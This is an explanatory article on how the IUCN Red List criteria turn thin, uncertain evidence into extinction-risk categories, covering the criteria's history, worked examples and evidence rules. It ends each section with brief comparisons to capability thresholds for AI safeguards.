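# The IUCN Red List criteria as trigger rules for sparse data, and what AI capability thresholds could take from them

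## What the Red List is and why it needed rules for thin data

The IUCN Red List of Threatened Species is a worldwide inventory that sorts animals, plants and fungi by their risk of extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a union of governments and conservation organisations, has kept it since 1964. Thousands of specialists, most of them unpaid, assess species one at a time and assign each a category, such as Vulnerable or Endangered. Other specialists review each assessment before the IUCN publishes it. The IUCN aims to reassess every species within ten years, and within five if it can.

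Assessors have to reach most of these verdicts before they have good data. Nobody has ever counted the population of most species, and proving a decline takes years of repeated surveys. A species in real trouble may die out before then, so the Red List needs a way to reach a defensible judgement earlier, on whatever evidence exists.

Two species that were moved to Endangered in April 2026 illustrate how mixed that evidence is. According to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026), the fur seal population has fallen by 50% since 2000 because the seals have less food. The penguin was listed mostly because changes in sea ice are projected to halve its population by the 2080s.

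The sei whale is a harder case because it lives in deep water far from shore, where surveys are difficult. As Nitnaware reported in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (2026), the IUCN puts the world population at about 45,000 mature individuals (those capable of reproduction), up from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s. These figures are projections rather than counts. The IUCN also estimates that the population is still 50 to 70% below its 1956 level, a wide range. On this evidence, the IUCN moved the whale from Endangered to Vulnerable in December 2026.

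### The nine categories

The Red List has nine categories. The first seven are ordered from extinction to the lowest risk, and the last two do not indicate a level of risk.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extinct | Assessors have no serious doubt that every member of the species is dead |
| Extinct in the Wild | The species survives only in captivity, in cultivation or well outside its former range |
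| Critically Endangered | Extremely high risk of extinction in the wild |
| Endangered | Very high risk of extinction in the wild |
| Vulnerable | High risk of extinction in the wild |
| Near Threatened | The species falls short of Vulnerable, but only just, or will probably qualify soon |
| Least Concern | Assessors have evaluated the species and it is not close to qualifying as Vulnerable |
| Data Deficient | There is too little information for any judgement of extinction risk |
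| Not Evaluated | Nobody has yet assessed the species against the criteria |

On the Red List, "threatened" covers only the categories Critically Endangered, Endangered and Vulnerable. A species qualifies for one of these by meeting at least one of five criteria, lettered A to E, which compare quantities such as population size, rate of decline or size of range with numerical thresholds.

The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, has been in many of the table's categories. Hunters had wiped it out in the wild by the 1970s. Zoos and governments then bred it in captivity and released it across several countries, and more than 1,200 mature animals now live wild in Saudi Arabia, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. The species moved from Endangered to Vulnerable in 2011 and, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026), from Vulnerable to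 Near Threatened in December 2026. It therefore no longer counts as threatened on the Red List, although drought, overgrazing and construction still put pressure on it.

The Red List keeps every species that assessors have evaluated, including the common ones, so a recovering species changes category but stays on the list. *Tachan de la Lista Roja dos especies, pero otras peligran* (Varona, 2026), a news agency report, wrongly says in its headline that the whale and the oryx are off the list.

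Least Concern is also easy to misread, since it can sound as if the species is doing well. *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, a 2026 review of the whole system by Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, explains that the category means only that extinction in the near future is unlikely. A species can have lost most of its former range, settled at a low but stable level, and still be Least Concern. The reviewers all hold positions in the IUCN or its specialist network, so they are not independent, but they are well placed to say what the list is for. They write that its primary purpose is to categorise species by their current risk of extinction. Governments, funders and companies also use it for many other purposes, including decisions about protected areas, trade and grants, but the IUCN never meant the category alone to determine who gets funding.

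The labels Data Deficient and Not Evaluated are also easy to confuse, and neither is a reason to treat a species as safe. Data Deficient means that assessors examined the species but could not determine its extinction risk, while Not Evaluated means that nobody has assessed it.

### From expert judgement to fixed rules

The early lists had no numerical criteria. The IUCN began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s, in what it called Red Data Books. The first two volumes, on mammals and birds, appeared in 1966 in loose-leaf binders so that specialists could replace pages as news came in. By the 1980s the entries had grown into long, thoroughly documented accounts, but whoever compiled an entry still had to judge how steep a decline made a species endangered. A bird expert and a fish expert could set quite different thresholds, and readers had no way to compare them.

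During the 1980s the IUCN's Species Survival Commission, the network of volunteer specialists behind the assessments, came to believe it needed a system that was more consistent and easier to check. In 1987 its steering committee appointed Georgina Mace, a biologist then working at the National Zoo Federation and the Zoological Society of London, to lead the design of a new one. Mace and the population biologist Russell Lande published a first proposal in 1991. Hundreds of the commission's members reviewed it and tested it on the species they knew, and several revisions followed. The IUCN's council adopted the new system in 1994.

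Assessors first tested the criteria on a large scale the same year, when they applied them to all the world's birds. Mammals followed, and then a world list of threatened trees. At the IUCN's congress in 1996, a dispute over whether the rules suited commercially fished marine species led to another round of review. The council adopted a revised version in 2000, and the IUCN published it in 2001. Assessors still use that version's categories and thresholds, although the guidelines for applying them have changed many times.

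In 1997 critics complained that, even with numerical rules, outsiders often could not find out which data a listing was based on. The complaint was fair, because a threshold is of little use to readers who cannot see the number the assessor compared with it. The IUCN responded with stricter documentation requirements and peer review.

### How many species, and how little data

After the update of 3 December 2026, the list holds 180,090 species, of which 50,633 are threatened, according to both Varona and Hooray News. In October 2025 it held 172,620 species, of which 48,646 were threatened, according to the IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). In 2006 it held only about 40,000 species.

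About 28% of assessed species are threatened in both of the recent totals. That share can't be assumed to hold for all life on Earth, because the assessed species are not a random sample. Specialists have assessed almost all the species in some groups and very few in others. Akçakaya and colleagues count 76,864 plants, 64,754 vertebrates and 29,682 invertebrates on the list in 2025, which leaves roughly 1,300 other species, including fungi. Vertebrates are a small minority of named species but make up 38% of the list, while only a tiny fraction of arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) are on it.

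Fungi are even further behind. IUCN (2025) reported that it had assessed more than 1,000 species, which is less than 1% of the roughly 155,000 known. Our World in Data's *Number of described species* (2026) warns that many species have not been scientifically described, and that even the counts of described species are out of date for some groups. Assessors have no name to enter for an undescribed species. Our World in Data (2025) therefore considers the number of threatened species a serious underestimate, especially for insects, plants and fungi.

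Organised effort can close part of this gap. Botanic Gardens Conservation International, which coordinates a global assessment of trees, announced in *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) that the December update had added more than 1,300 tree assessments, over 700 of them for species from Brazil. Trees now make up more than a quarter of the list, and about 95% of countries and territories have assessments for more than 80% of their native trees. The same update included what the IUCN calls the first comprehensive global assessment of freshwater molluscs, the snails and mussels of rivers and lakes, whose plight had been largely absent from the global totals. Of the 5,586 species covered, assessors found 44% threatened and 2.2% extinct, compared with 0.4% extinct among other freshwater animals.

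Assessors can list a species without knowing how many individuals it has. Akçakaya and colleagues acknowledge that for many species, particularly fishes, invertebrates and plants, there are often no data on population size or trend. Assessors then have to work from other evidence, such as where people have found the species, how much of its forest is still standing, and whether a disease or an invasive predator has arrived. Some of this evidence is good. For example, satellite images can show quite precisely how much forest has been lost, but they can't show how many of the snails in it died, so the assessor has to infer that.

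### Trigger rules and the two ways to be wrong

The Red List criteria are trigger rules, which are rules fixed in advance that define what evidence is enough to change a status or set off an action. Meeting the Red List criteria changes a species' status, and governments, funders and conservation groups then decide what to do about the species.

Fixing the rule in advance means that assessors on different continents, working on very different organisms, apply the same standard. It also makes it harder to change the standard for a particular species, which matters when that species is a valuable timber tree or a popular animal whose supporters want it listed as more threatened.

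No rule of this kind avoids error when the evidence is weak. An assessor can list a species that is not at risk, which is a false alarm, or fail to list one that is, which is a miss. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 beetle species are heading for extinction. Under a loose rule, assessors might list 95 of those 100 along with 180 of the 900 safe ones, for 5 misses and 180 false alarms. Under a strict rule, they might list only 60 of the 100 and 20 of the 900, for 40 misses and 20 false alarms. Which rule is better depends on how bad it is to lose a species that nobody tried to save, compared with spending money and attention on one that was never in danger. Better data would reduce both errors at once, but the assessor has to decide without them.

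Akçakaya and colleagues stress this trade-off when they discuss proposals to change the criteria. They point out that a rule certain to include every species at risk may also include many whose risk is negligible. They want anyone who proposes a new criterion to consider both errors.

The same review describes the three ways the system handles missing and uncertain information. A species needs to meet only one of several criteria, so it can still be assessed when one kind of data is missing. Assessors can enter an uncertain quantity as a range with a best estimate and carry the uncertainty through to the result. When the information is too poor to support any inference about risk, they can classify the species as Data Deficient.

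Developers of artificial intelligence, and the governments that regulate them, face a similar decision. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A company might decide that once a model can give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon, it must guard the model more closely against theft and restrict what the public can do with it. The company has to judge whether a model has reached that level before any harm is seen, because the safeguards are meant to prevent it. The evidence is thin here too. Tests cover only part of the ability in question, and a model may do better for a determined user than it did for the testers, or do well on written questions but be of little help in a laboratory. A wrong judgment can place burdensome restrictions on a harmless model or let a dangerous one into use. Some thresholds rest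 on a single measure, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which is easy to count but only loosely related to what the model can do. Could thresholds instead use several criteria, any one of which is enough, accept ranges when exact values are unknown, and allow an explicit verdict of "cannot tell"?

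## Five criteria, any one of which is enough

A species can approach extinction in several ways. An abundant fish can lose most of its numbers within a few decades. A shrub population can stay at a few hundred plants for centuries, but if they all grow on one hillside, a quarry could destroy them. No single measurement would catch both risks, so a species needs to meet only one of the Red List's five criteria to be listed as threatened.

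The thresholds in the table come from IUCN (2012), the second edition of the official text of version 3.1, and are unchanged from the first edition, IUCN (2001). Where a cell gives both years and generations, the longer period applies, and no period may extend more than 100 years into the future.

| Criterion | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: population reduction over 10 years or 3 generations, with causes that are reversible, understood and over | at least 90% | at least 70% | at least 50% |
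| A2, A3, A4: other population reduction over 10 years or 3 generations | at least 80% | at least 50% | at least 30% |
| B1: extent of occurrence | under 100 km² | under 5,000 km² | under 20,000 km² |
| B2: area of occupancy | under 10 km² | under 500 km² | under 2,000 km² |
| B1 and B2 also require two of: (a) severe fragmentation or few locations; (b) continuing decline; (c) extreme fluctuations | for (a): 1 location | for (a): at most 5 locations | for (a): at most 10 locations |
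| C: mature individuals | under 250 | under 2,500 | under 10,000 |
| C also requires either C1: continuing decline of a set size | at least 25% in 3 years or 1 generation | at least 20% in 5 years or 2 generations | at least 10% in 10 years or 3 generations |
| or C2: continuing decline of any size, plus extreme fluctuations or one of these population structures | at most 50 mature individuals in each subpopulation, or at least 90% in one | at most 250 in each, or at least 95% in one | at most 1,000 in each, or all in one |
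| D: mature individuals | under 50 | under 250 | under 1,000 (D1) |
| D2: very restricted range with a serious threat | does not apply | does not apply | typically under 20 km² or at most 5 locations |
| E: modelled probability of extinction in the wild | at least 50% in 10 years or 3 generations | at least 20% in 20 years or 5 generations | at least 10% in 100 years |

### What each criterion measures

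Criterion A is about how fast a population declines, whatever its size. The decline can lie in the past (A2), in the future (A3) or in a period that includes both (A4). A fast decline is dangerous even for a common species, as the IUCN explained in *Background to IUCN's system for classifying threatened species* (2000), a paper for CITES, the international treaty on wildlife trade. One of its graphs plots time to extinction against population size and shows that a steady exponential decline is serious at every size. At a continuous rate of decline of 5% a year, 1,000 animals dwindle to one in about 138 years, and a million take about 276 years, only twice as long.

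A1 is the lenient version because it requires a steeper decline for each category. It applies only when the causes of the decline are clearly reversible, understood and over. A species that has lost 60% of its population is Vulnerable under A1. If nobody knows why it declined, A2 applies and the species is Endangered, so not knowing the cause makes the listing more severe. A1 may explain why the sei whale is now listed as Vulnerable. A population 50 to 70% below its 1956 level would be Endangered under A2, but almost all of that range is Vulnerable under A1, which would apply if the assessors took large-scale whaling to be over.

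Criterion B is about where a species lives. Assessors can measure the range in two ways: as extent of occurrence, the area of the smallest convex polygon around all the sites where the species occurs, or as area of occupancy, the area it actually occupies, counted in grid cells. A small range alone isn't enough. The species must also show at least two of three further signs:

- It is severely fragmented, meaning that most individuals live in small, isolated groups that may die out with little chance of recolonisation, or it has very few "locations". A location is an area in which a single threatening event could rapidly affect every individual present. A butterfly living in 30 meadows that one dam would flood has one location.
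- Its range, its habitat, its numbers or the number of places where it lives is in continuing decline. The decline can be of any size.
- Its range or numbers fluctuate extremely, typically more than tenfold.

Criterion C covers populations that are both small and declining. Its limits on population size are fairly generous, up to 10,000 mature individuals for Vulnerable, because it also requires evidence of decline. This can be a decline of a set size (C1), or any continuing decline (C2) if the population also fluctuates extremely, is split into small subpopulations or is almost all in one place.

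Criterion D covers populations so small that they are in danger even without a decline. In a population of a few dozen, chance events such as several deaths in one winter or a generation with hardly any females can wipe out the species. According to the CITES paper, this kind of chance is unlikely to matter in populations of more than 100 individuals, but bad years and catastrophes threaten populations of every size. D2, which applies only to the Vulnerable category, covers species with a tiny range and a threat that could push them to Critically Endangered or Extinct in a very short time.

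Criterion E uses a calculated probability of extinction. The usual method is population viability analysis, in which a computer simulates births, deaths and random bad years many times and counts how often the population dies out. The thresholds are 50% in ten years, 20% in twenty years and 10% in a hundred years. These are far apart, equivalent to about 6.7%, 1.1% and 0.1% a year if the risk is the same every year.

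### "Or" between the criteria, "and" inside them

At workshops in 1992, specialists drafted separate criteria for higher vertebrates, lower vertebrates, invertebrates and plants. The drafts overlapped so much that a group of eight merged them into a single set. The IUCN's paper for CITES describes the merged criteria as independent filters. A species that meets the thresholds of one criterion qualifies, even if it fails the others or they could never apply to it.

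Each species needs only one criterion that suits it. A shark that roams three oceans will never have a small enough range for criterion B, however close it comes to extinction, but it can still qualify under A. The IUCN found this hard to explain. According to the same paper, many users first thought the system must be flawed because no one set of criteria can suit every species.

Assessors cannot know in advance which criterion will matter, so they have to test each species against every criterion for which they have data. They then list it in the highest category for which it qualifies under any criterion and publish the criteria it met for that category as a code. "Vulnerable C2a(ii)", an example from the current guidelines, IUCN (2024), means that the species has fewer than 10,000 mature individuals, that their number is in continuing decline and that they all live in one subpopulation.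 The code lets readers see which facts the listing depends on and challenge them. If one of those facts changes, assessors have to go through all the criteria again before lowering the category, because the species may still qualify under another criterion.

Criteria B and C join their conditions with "and" because a small range or a modest population is often harmless. Many species have survived on small oceanic islands for a very long time. *Clarifying misconceptions of extinction risk assessment with the IUCN Red List* (Collen, Dulvy and colleagues, 2016) cites these naturally rare species as the reason range size alone can't justify a listing under B. If range size were enough, a snail doing fine on the only island where it lives would be in the same category as one whose last forest is disappearing.

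Because B requires a small range and at least two of three further conditions, it can also miss a species in decline. A plant with a tiny range may be declining, but if nobody has revisited its habitat, there may be no evidence of decline or fluctuation, and without that it can't meet two of the conditions. It may still qualify under D2 if there is a plausible threat, but only as Vulnerable.

### Why the worst result counts

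Averaging the results of the criteria, instead of taking the worst, can hide a severe decline. Suppose a seabird has lost 85% of its population in three generations but still has 400,000 mature individuals spread over a vast range. It is Critically Endangered under A and doesn't qualify under B, C or D. If not qualifying scores 0, Vulnerable 1, Endangered 2 and Critically Endangered 3, the bird's average over these four criteria is 0.75, which is below Vulnerable, even though its range and remaining numbers do nothing to stop the decline.

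Collen and colleagues compare the Red List rule to how emergency-room doctors work. The doctors focus on a patient's most severe symptoms, because in an average the good symptoms would cancel out the bad ones. A patient having a heart attack needs treatment for it even if their temperature is normal and their lungs are clear.

Averaging would also work badly with missing data. If nobody had measured the seabird's range, the average over the remaining three criteria would rise from 0.75 to 1, and the bird would become Vulnerable because of a gap in the records. Under the highest-category rule, the bird's category would be the same with or without the range data.

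Critics have objected that the highest category may rest on the poorest data. For example, a species may appear safe under two criteria with good evidence but qualify as Endangered under a third, based on a rough inference from habitat loss. Collen and colleagues mention the option of leaving out criteria with weaker data, but prefer the worst reliable result because decisions are urgent and information is limited. This choice accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but doesn't show that the worst result is the most accurate. The minimum standards of evidence for each criterion, covered in a later section, exclude some of the weakest inferences.

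The hospital comparison is older than the 2016 paper, and the IUCN first used it to make a different point. In the CITES paper of 2000, it illustrates the order of work, in which hospital staff first find the patients who need urgent attention, then specialists diagnose the problem and design the cure. Assessors likewise look for symptoms of endangerment, such as falling numbers or a shrinking range, and can list a species without knowing the cause. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that it is often easier to establish that a species is threatened than to establish why. Because the criteria rely on symptoms, they still work when a new disease or another unfamiliar threat appears, and nobody has to prove cause and effect while the population falls.

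Causes still matter for some of the criteria. Assessors must understand the cause of the decline to use the lenient thresholds of A1, know the main threat to count locations, and name a plausible threat to use D2.

### A frog that nobody has counted

An invented species, a small stream frog that surveyors have found at 14 sites in one mountain range, shows how the rules work together. The convex polygon around the sites covers 3,200 km². The sites fall in 14 grid cells of 2 by 2 kilometres, which gives an area of occupancy of 56 km². They lie in four river valleys, each with its own logging concession. Satellite images show that the forest along the streams shrank by 12% in ten years and is still shrinking. Nobody has counted the frogs or modelled their future.

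- Criterion A: Three generations of this frog take less than ten years, so the period is ten years. The only clue to the population trend is the forest. If the frogs declined in step with it, they declined by 12%, which is well short of 30%. The frog does not meet A.
- Criterion B: Both the 3,200 km² and the 56 km² are within the limits for Endangered and too large for Critically Endangered. Clearing one concession could rapidly affect all the frogs in that valley, so the four valleys count as four locations, and Endangered allows five. The forest is in continuing decline. That makes two of the three further signs, and the frog is Endangered.
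- Criterion C: The number of mature individuals is unknown, so the assessors can't apply it.
- Criterion D: They can't apply the limits on population size here either. D2 might fit, since the frog has fewer than five locations, but it could give no more than Vulnerable.
- Criterion E: There is no model.

The frog is Endangered, with the code B1ab(iii)+2ab(iii), on the strength of a few dots on a map and some satellite images.

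If the forest were stable, the frog would have only one of the three signs and would not qualify under B, despite its small range. If a survey found 60,000 mature frogs, the species would not meet C or D but would still be Endangered under B. If the survey instead found only 180, with no more than 50 in any valley, and the assessors inferred from the shrinking forest that the frogs were declining too, the species would be Critically Endangered under C2.

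Applying an additional criterion can therefore raise a species' category or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The category can fall only if the evidence behind the criterion that decided the listing changes. For example, Collen and colleagues reported in 2016 that more consistent measurement of extent of occurrence was moving hundreds of birds, mammals and amphibians to lower categories.

### Where the numbers come from

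According to the IUCN guidelines, the highest threshold in criterion A is 90% because a species might die out before anyone could classify it if the figure were much closer to 100%. The lowest is 30%. The IUCN raised it from the 1994 version's 20% so that assessors could better tell a real reduction from an ordinary fluctuation. The other thresholds are spread more or less evenly between the two. The length of the period is also a compromise, because a real decline is hard to tell from a few bad years over a short period, and estimates become unreliable over a long one.

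Theory helped with the population sizes but did not supply exact numbers. The CITES paper says that to avoid damage from inbreeding in the short term, a species needs an effective population of at least 50, which roughly means 50 individuals that contribute equally to the next generation. The effective population is usually 10 to 20% of the actual one, so 50 corresponds to 250 to 500 animals. Keeping over 90% of the variation in traits such as body size for thousands of years requires an effective population of at least 5,000, and preventing a slow build-up of mildly harmful mutations requires 10,000 to 100,000. Because the answer depends so heavily on the goal and the underlying quantities are so hard to estimate, the paper treats these figures as a guide to which dangers matter most and warns against using them as real thresholds.

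The drafting group settled the values through consultation. In 1993 it published its proposal in a newsletter that went to all 7,000 members of the Species Survival Commission. By the end of August it had received more than 70 letters and reports, with trial results for over 500 species, from mosses and orchids to crocodiles and African primates. The IUCN text of 2012 describes the values as generally judged appropriate, "even if no formal justification for these values exists".

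In its guidelines, the IUCN accepts that the thresholds are subjective but denies that they are arbitrary. Extinction risk is continuous, and no biological fact determines where Endangered should end and Critically Endangered begin, so the IUCN set the thresholds with the aim of producing a useful list. Conservationists would learn very little from the categories if nearly every species, or almost none, were classed as threatened. In groups that assessors have covered completely or sampled at random, the share of species in each threatened category is neither negligible nor overwhelming.

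This is a reasonable defence of the lines as a way of sorting species, but it doesn't show whether a species just over the Endangered line under criterion B faces the same danger as one just over it under criterion A. The IUCN set the levels for each criterion separately and aimed only for "broad consistency" between them.

### Which criteria assessors use most

Criterion B is the most widely used, and Akçakaya and colleagues report that its use has been growing. This is probably because, as the frog illustrates, B needs no population count, and maps and satellite images are much easier to get than repeated surveys. Criterion E is at the other extreme, and Collen and colleagues found that assessors had seldom used it. They also found that each criterion's share of threatened species is broadly similar among vertebrates and other organisms. The exception was the cnidarians, which include corals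 and jellyfish. Assessors had relied more on A for this group because they expected a single threat to cause large declines.

*Applying habitat and population-density models to land-cover time series to inform IUCN* (Santini, Butchart and colleagues, 2019) gives a rough comparison of the criteria by applying the same method to 14,603 land birds and mammals. The researchers combined satellite maps for 1992 to 2015 with each species' range and preferred habitat, and used models to predict how many animals the remaining habitat could hold. They estimated that 1,246 species were threatened. Of these, 741 reached their category under B1, 326 under B2, 278 under D because of a very small population, 78 under C1 and 37 under A2. Some species qualified under several criteria.

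The figure for A2 is low partly because the satellite maps show forest loss but not hunting, so a species that hunters are wiping out in intact habitat looks safe. Using maps as the main input also explains part of B's lead.

Criterion B combines several conditions. In their main results, Santini and colleagues required a small range and a continuing loss of habitat but left out fragmentation. When they added severe fragmentation, which B requires unless another sign is present, substantially fewer species qualified. The size of the drop depended on how they defined a small fragment, which the IUCN does not do. They tried five definitions for birds and ten for mammals, including fragments of under 100 km² and fragments that could hold fewer than 500 animals. A vague word in one condition can therefore change whether many species qualify, even when the thresholds are sound.

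### The price of "or"

Each added criterion can catch more threatened species, but it can also list more safe ones by mistake. Suppose each criterion wrongly flags 5% of safe species, and the errors are independent. The probability that none of the five flags a given safe species is then 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the combined false-alarm rate is about 23%. Among 900 safe species, a single criterion would flag 45, and all five together would flag about 204.

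Because meeting any one criterion is enough, a species at risk is less likely to be missed. If each criterion alone missed 40% of at-risk species, and those errors were independent, the chance that all five would miss a given at-risk species would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

| Criteria that assessors can apply | Safe species wrongly listed | At-risk species missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |
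| 4 | 19% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |

The 5% and 40% are invented, and the assumption of independence is too strong. C and D both use the number of mature individuals, so one bad count can mislead assessors under both. B1 and B2 usually start from the same sighting records. Overlapping errors lower the combined false-alarm rate. It would stay at 5% if all five criteria always went wrong together, and would be about 14% if half of each criterion's false alarms came from a cause shared by all five and the rest were independent. Overlap also reduces the benefit, because criteria that fail together miss the same species.

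There are two ways to limit false alarms. One is to make each criterion stricter. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5% with five independent criteria, each could wrongly flag only about 1% of safe species, and each would then miss more threatened ones. The other is to require several signs within a criterion, as B and C do. Suppose 20% of safe species have a small range, and 20% show each of the three further signs in B, all independently. About 10% would then show at least two of the three signs, and only about 2% would also have a small range. Requiring several signs within a criterion thus offsets some of the false alarms that come from letting any one criterion suffice.

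Taking the highest category that any criterion gives also tends to overstate risk for species with many uncertain measurements, because an overestimate is more likely than the other estimates to set the category. This bias is smaller for species with only one usable criterion.

### Why A to D list more species than E

Mace and Lande's 1991 proposal defined the categories by probability of extinction, and the other rules were meant to correspond approximately to those probabilities. The drafters later made extinction probability just one of five criteria, criterion E, because according to the CITES paper it would have been difficult to show that the other criteria matched those levels of risk.

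For the same reason, "Endangered" implies a 20% chance of extinction within twenty years only for species that qualified under E. Collen and colleagues warn against applying that figure to species that qualified under A to D, because it is uncertain how the measurements used in those criteria relate to the probability of extinction.

Some studies suggest that when assessors test a species against all five criteria, it is more likely to qualify under A to D than under E. The IUCN offers several explanations. One is that a reliable model for E takes more data and analysis than the other criteria, so the work on E is often incomplete. Another is that a species is more likely to meet at least one of four criteria than to meet one in particular, even if each criterion corresponded on average to the same extinction risk. In the table above, four criteria together flag 19% of safe species, compared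 with 5% for a single one.

The remaining explanation is that the thresholds in A to D may be more cautious than those in E, and the IUCN argues that they should be. A good model under E includes everything known to affect the population, while each of the other criteria uses only part of this information. Assessors who have data for only one or two of those criteria can easily miss a species that belongs on the list, and lower thresholds partly make up for this.

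It is less clear whether the thresholds are that cautious. The IUCN cites work by Gärdenfors (2000) that suggests criteria A to D are more precautionary than E. It also cites Keith and colleagues (2004), who found that A to D may not be very precautionary, particularly when data are limited. Both findings could be right. A species with plenty of data can be assessed against all four criteria, but one with little data may be assessed against only one, and in the invented figures above a single criterion misses 40% of the species at risk. The "or" rule is best at preventing misses when several criteria are usable, which is least often the case for species that nobody has studied.

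## How weak evidence and ranges become one category

When nobody has counted a species, the evidence may be satellite images of a forest, catch records from two fishing ports, or the opinion of the only botanist who has visited a site. The IUCN has rules on how good this evidence must be to count towards a criterion, and on how to choose a category when a number could lie on either side of a threshold.

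### Five grades of evidence

In its current guidelines, the IUCN sorts evidence into five grades:

- Observed information comes straight from well-documented observations, such as a census of all known mature individuals.
- Estimated information requires a calculation with some assumptions. For example, ornithologists may count singing males along sample routes and work out the number of mature birds from the sex ratio and the share of males they think they heard.
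- Projected information is an estimate extended into the future, or to places nobody has surveyed. The expected halving of the emperor penguin population is a projection.
- Inferred information is in the same kind of units as the quantity of interest but doesn't measure it directly, so it needs more assumptions. If a fishery's catch falls by 40%, assessors can infer a decline in the fish, provided they assume that the boats fished as hard, as efficiently and in the same places as before. If they have data on those points, the decline counts as estimated.
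- Suspected information comes from a quantity in different units. The spread of a disease, or a decline in the quality of the habitat, may lead assessors to suspect that a population has fallen by a third.

Observed evidence ranks highest, followed by estimated and projected evidence, which rank equally, then inferred evidence, then suspected evidence. Differences among the first three affect only the documentation. Using inferred or suspected evidence instead can change the category, because some criteria do not accept those grades.

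| Criterion | Quantity | Lowest grade accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Population reduction | Suspected |
| B | Extent of occurrence, area of occupancy | Estimated |
| B | Continuing decline in range, habitat, locations, subpopulations or mature individuals | Inferred |
| C and D | Number of mature individuals | Estimated |
| C1 | Continuing decline of a set size | Estimated |
| C2 | Continuing decline in mature individuals | Inferred |
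| C2 | Size of the largest subpopulation | Estimated |
| E | Probability of extinction | Estimated |

The grade depends on the conclusion as well as the data. The invented stream frog from the previous section lives in a forest that shrank by 12% in ten years, according to satellite images. The loss of forest is at least inferred, which is enough for criterion B. If the frog is known to live only in that forest, a continuing decline in the number of frogs is also inferred, which is enough for C2. But a 12% decline in the number of frogs is only suspected, which is enough for criterion A but not for C1.

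A number below the threshold doesn't count if the evidence for it is graded too low. Assessors can calculate the number of mature individuals as *d* × *A* × *p*, where *d* is the population density, *A* the area and *p* the share of individuals that are mature. Suppose a tortoise lives at a density of 2 per km² across 150 km², and 60% of the animals are mature. That gives 180 mature individuals, which is few enough for Endangered under criterion D. But if the 60% comes from tortoises in one corner of the range, the total is an inference, so the tortoise does not meet D.

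This seems harsh on the tortoise, which may be down to 180 adults, but without a minimum grade, assessors could list almost any obscure species under D. People rarely see most insects, and a handful of sightings may mean only that few people have looked. Criterion A also depends on a single quantity but accepts the weakest evidence, so it is more open to false alarms. The IUCN probably accepts this because it would rather act on a reasoned suspicion than wait for years of surveys. Assessors must state the basis for their suspicion so that others can challenge it.

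### Three sources of uncertainty

Evidence of an acceptable grade can still leave a number uncertain. The IUCN distinguishes three causes: natural variability, vague terms and measurement error.

Natural variability usually causes the least trouble, because each quantity in the criteria refers to a set period or area. But sea turtles, for example, mature at different ages in different places, and the assessor has to find one figure that represents them all.

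Vague terms can divide assessors even when the data are good. The Red List assesses only wild populations. *Ambiguity in guideline definitions introduces assessor bias and influences consistency* describes how experts in different countries disagreed about whether fenced animals are wild. Some Australian assessors left out mammals in fenced reserves because they thought these populations could not sustain themselves, while assessors in New Zealand and South Africa counted such populations. Almost all of South Africa's national parks have fences, and leaving out the animals inside would have cut the number of lions by 4%, African wild dogs by 5% and cheetahs by 8%.

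By 2014 the IUCN's guidelines had settled part of this dispute. They do not count a population as wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive management, but they can count one that a fence protects from invasive predators. The terms "regularly" and "occasionally" are still open to interpretation. A population is not wild if people "regularly" add captive animals to keep it from dying out, but it is wild if they "occasionally" add them for genetic variety. The IUCN does not say how often people must add animals for it to count as "regularly".

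Measurement error is often the largest source of uncertainty. More data usually reduce it, but if the method is weak, they only increase confidence in a poor estimate.

Many errors in an estimate don't change a species' category, because the categories are broad. Uncertainty affects the category only when the plausible values fall on both sides of a threshold. *Improvements to the Red List Index* gives the example of a species with an estimated range of 500 km², which would still be Endangered under criterion B if the true figure were anywhere from 100 to 4,999 km² and the species met the other conditions.

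### From a plausible range to a published category

For each uncertain quantity, the assessor gives a best estimate and a plausible range. The range can come from a statistical interval, one expert's opinion or the consensus of a group, and the assessor has to justify the method. For statistical estimates, the IUCN suggests a 90% confidence or credible interval.

Almost no species has the data for such intervals, according to *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* (2020), a post that reports the views of Reşit Akçakaya, the lead author of the 2026 review. Academics may debate whether to use 90% or 95%, but most assessors are more practical, and some would rather not think about uncertainty at all.

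The assessor then chooses two settings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One is dispute tolerance, which controls how far extreme values are left out of the plausible range. Leaving out an extreme value makes sense if the value reflects one expert's bias, but doing so also makes the data look more certain. The IUCN recommends a low dispute tolerance, in most cases as low as 0, the setting that keeps the whole range.

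Risk tolerance is how far the assessor leans towards or away from a threatened category when the evidence allows both. A high value represents an evidentiary attitude, which means listing a species as threatened only on strong evidence. A low value represents a precautionary attitude. In 2001 the IUCN defined this as listing a species as threatened unless it is certain that it is not, but the current wording replaces "certain" with "highly likely". The IUCN wants assessors to be "precautionary but realistic", which it translates into a risk tolerance slightly below the midpoint, perhaps 0.40 to 0.49.

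A change in assessors' attitude to uncertainty can matter as much as new data. *Overfishing and climate change elevate extinction risk of endemic sharks and rays* describes a reassessment of species in the southwest Indian Ocean. The earlier assessment took an evidentiary attitude, which in practice meant waiting for monitoring data that hardly anyone collects for these fish. The new assessors took the precautionary attitude that the IUCN asks for. They considered where known or suspected fishing overlapped with each species' range and depth, together with how the species grows and breeds.

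When the plausible values fall on both sides of a threshold, the result is a range of categories. The assessor documents that range and the chosen attitudes, but the Red List publishes only one category. In 2001 the IUCN suggested a notation such as "EN (CR–VU)" for a species that is probably Endangered but could be anything from Critically Endangered to Vulnerable. A reader who sees only "Endangered" can't tell whether there was any doubt. If every category is plausible, the species is listed as Data Deficient.

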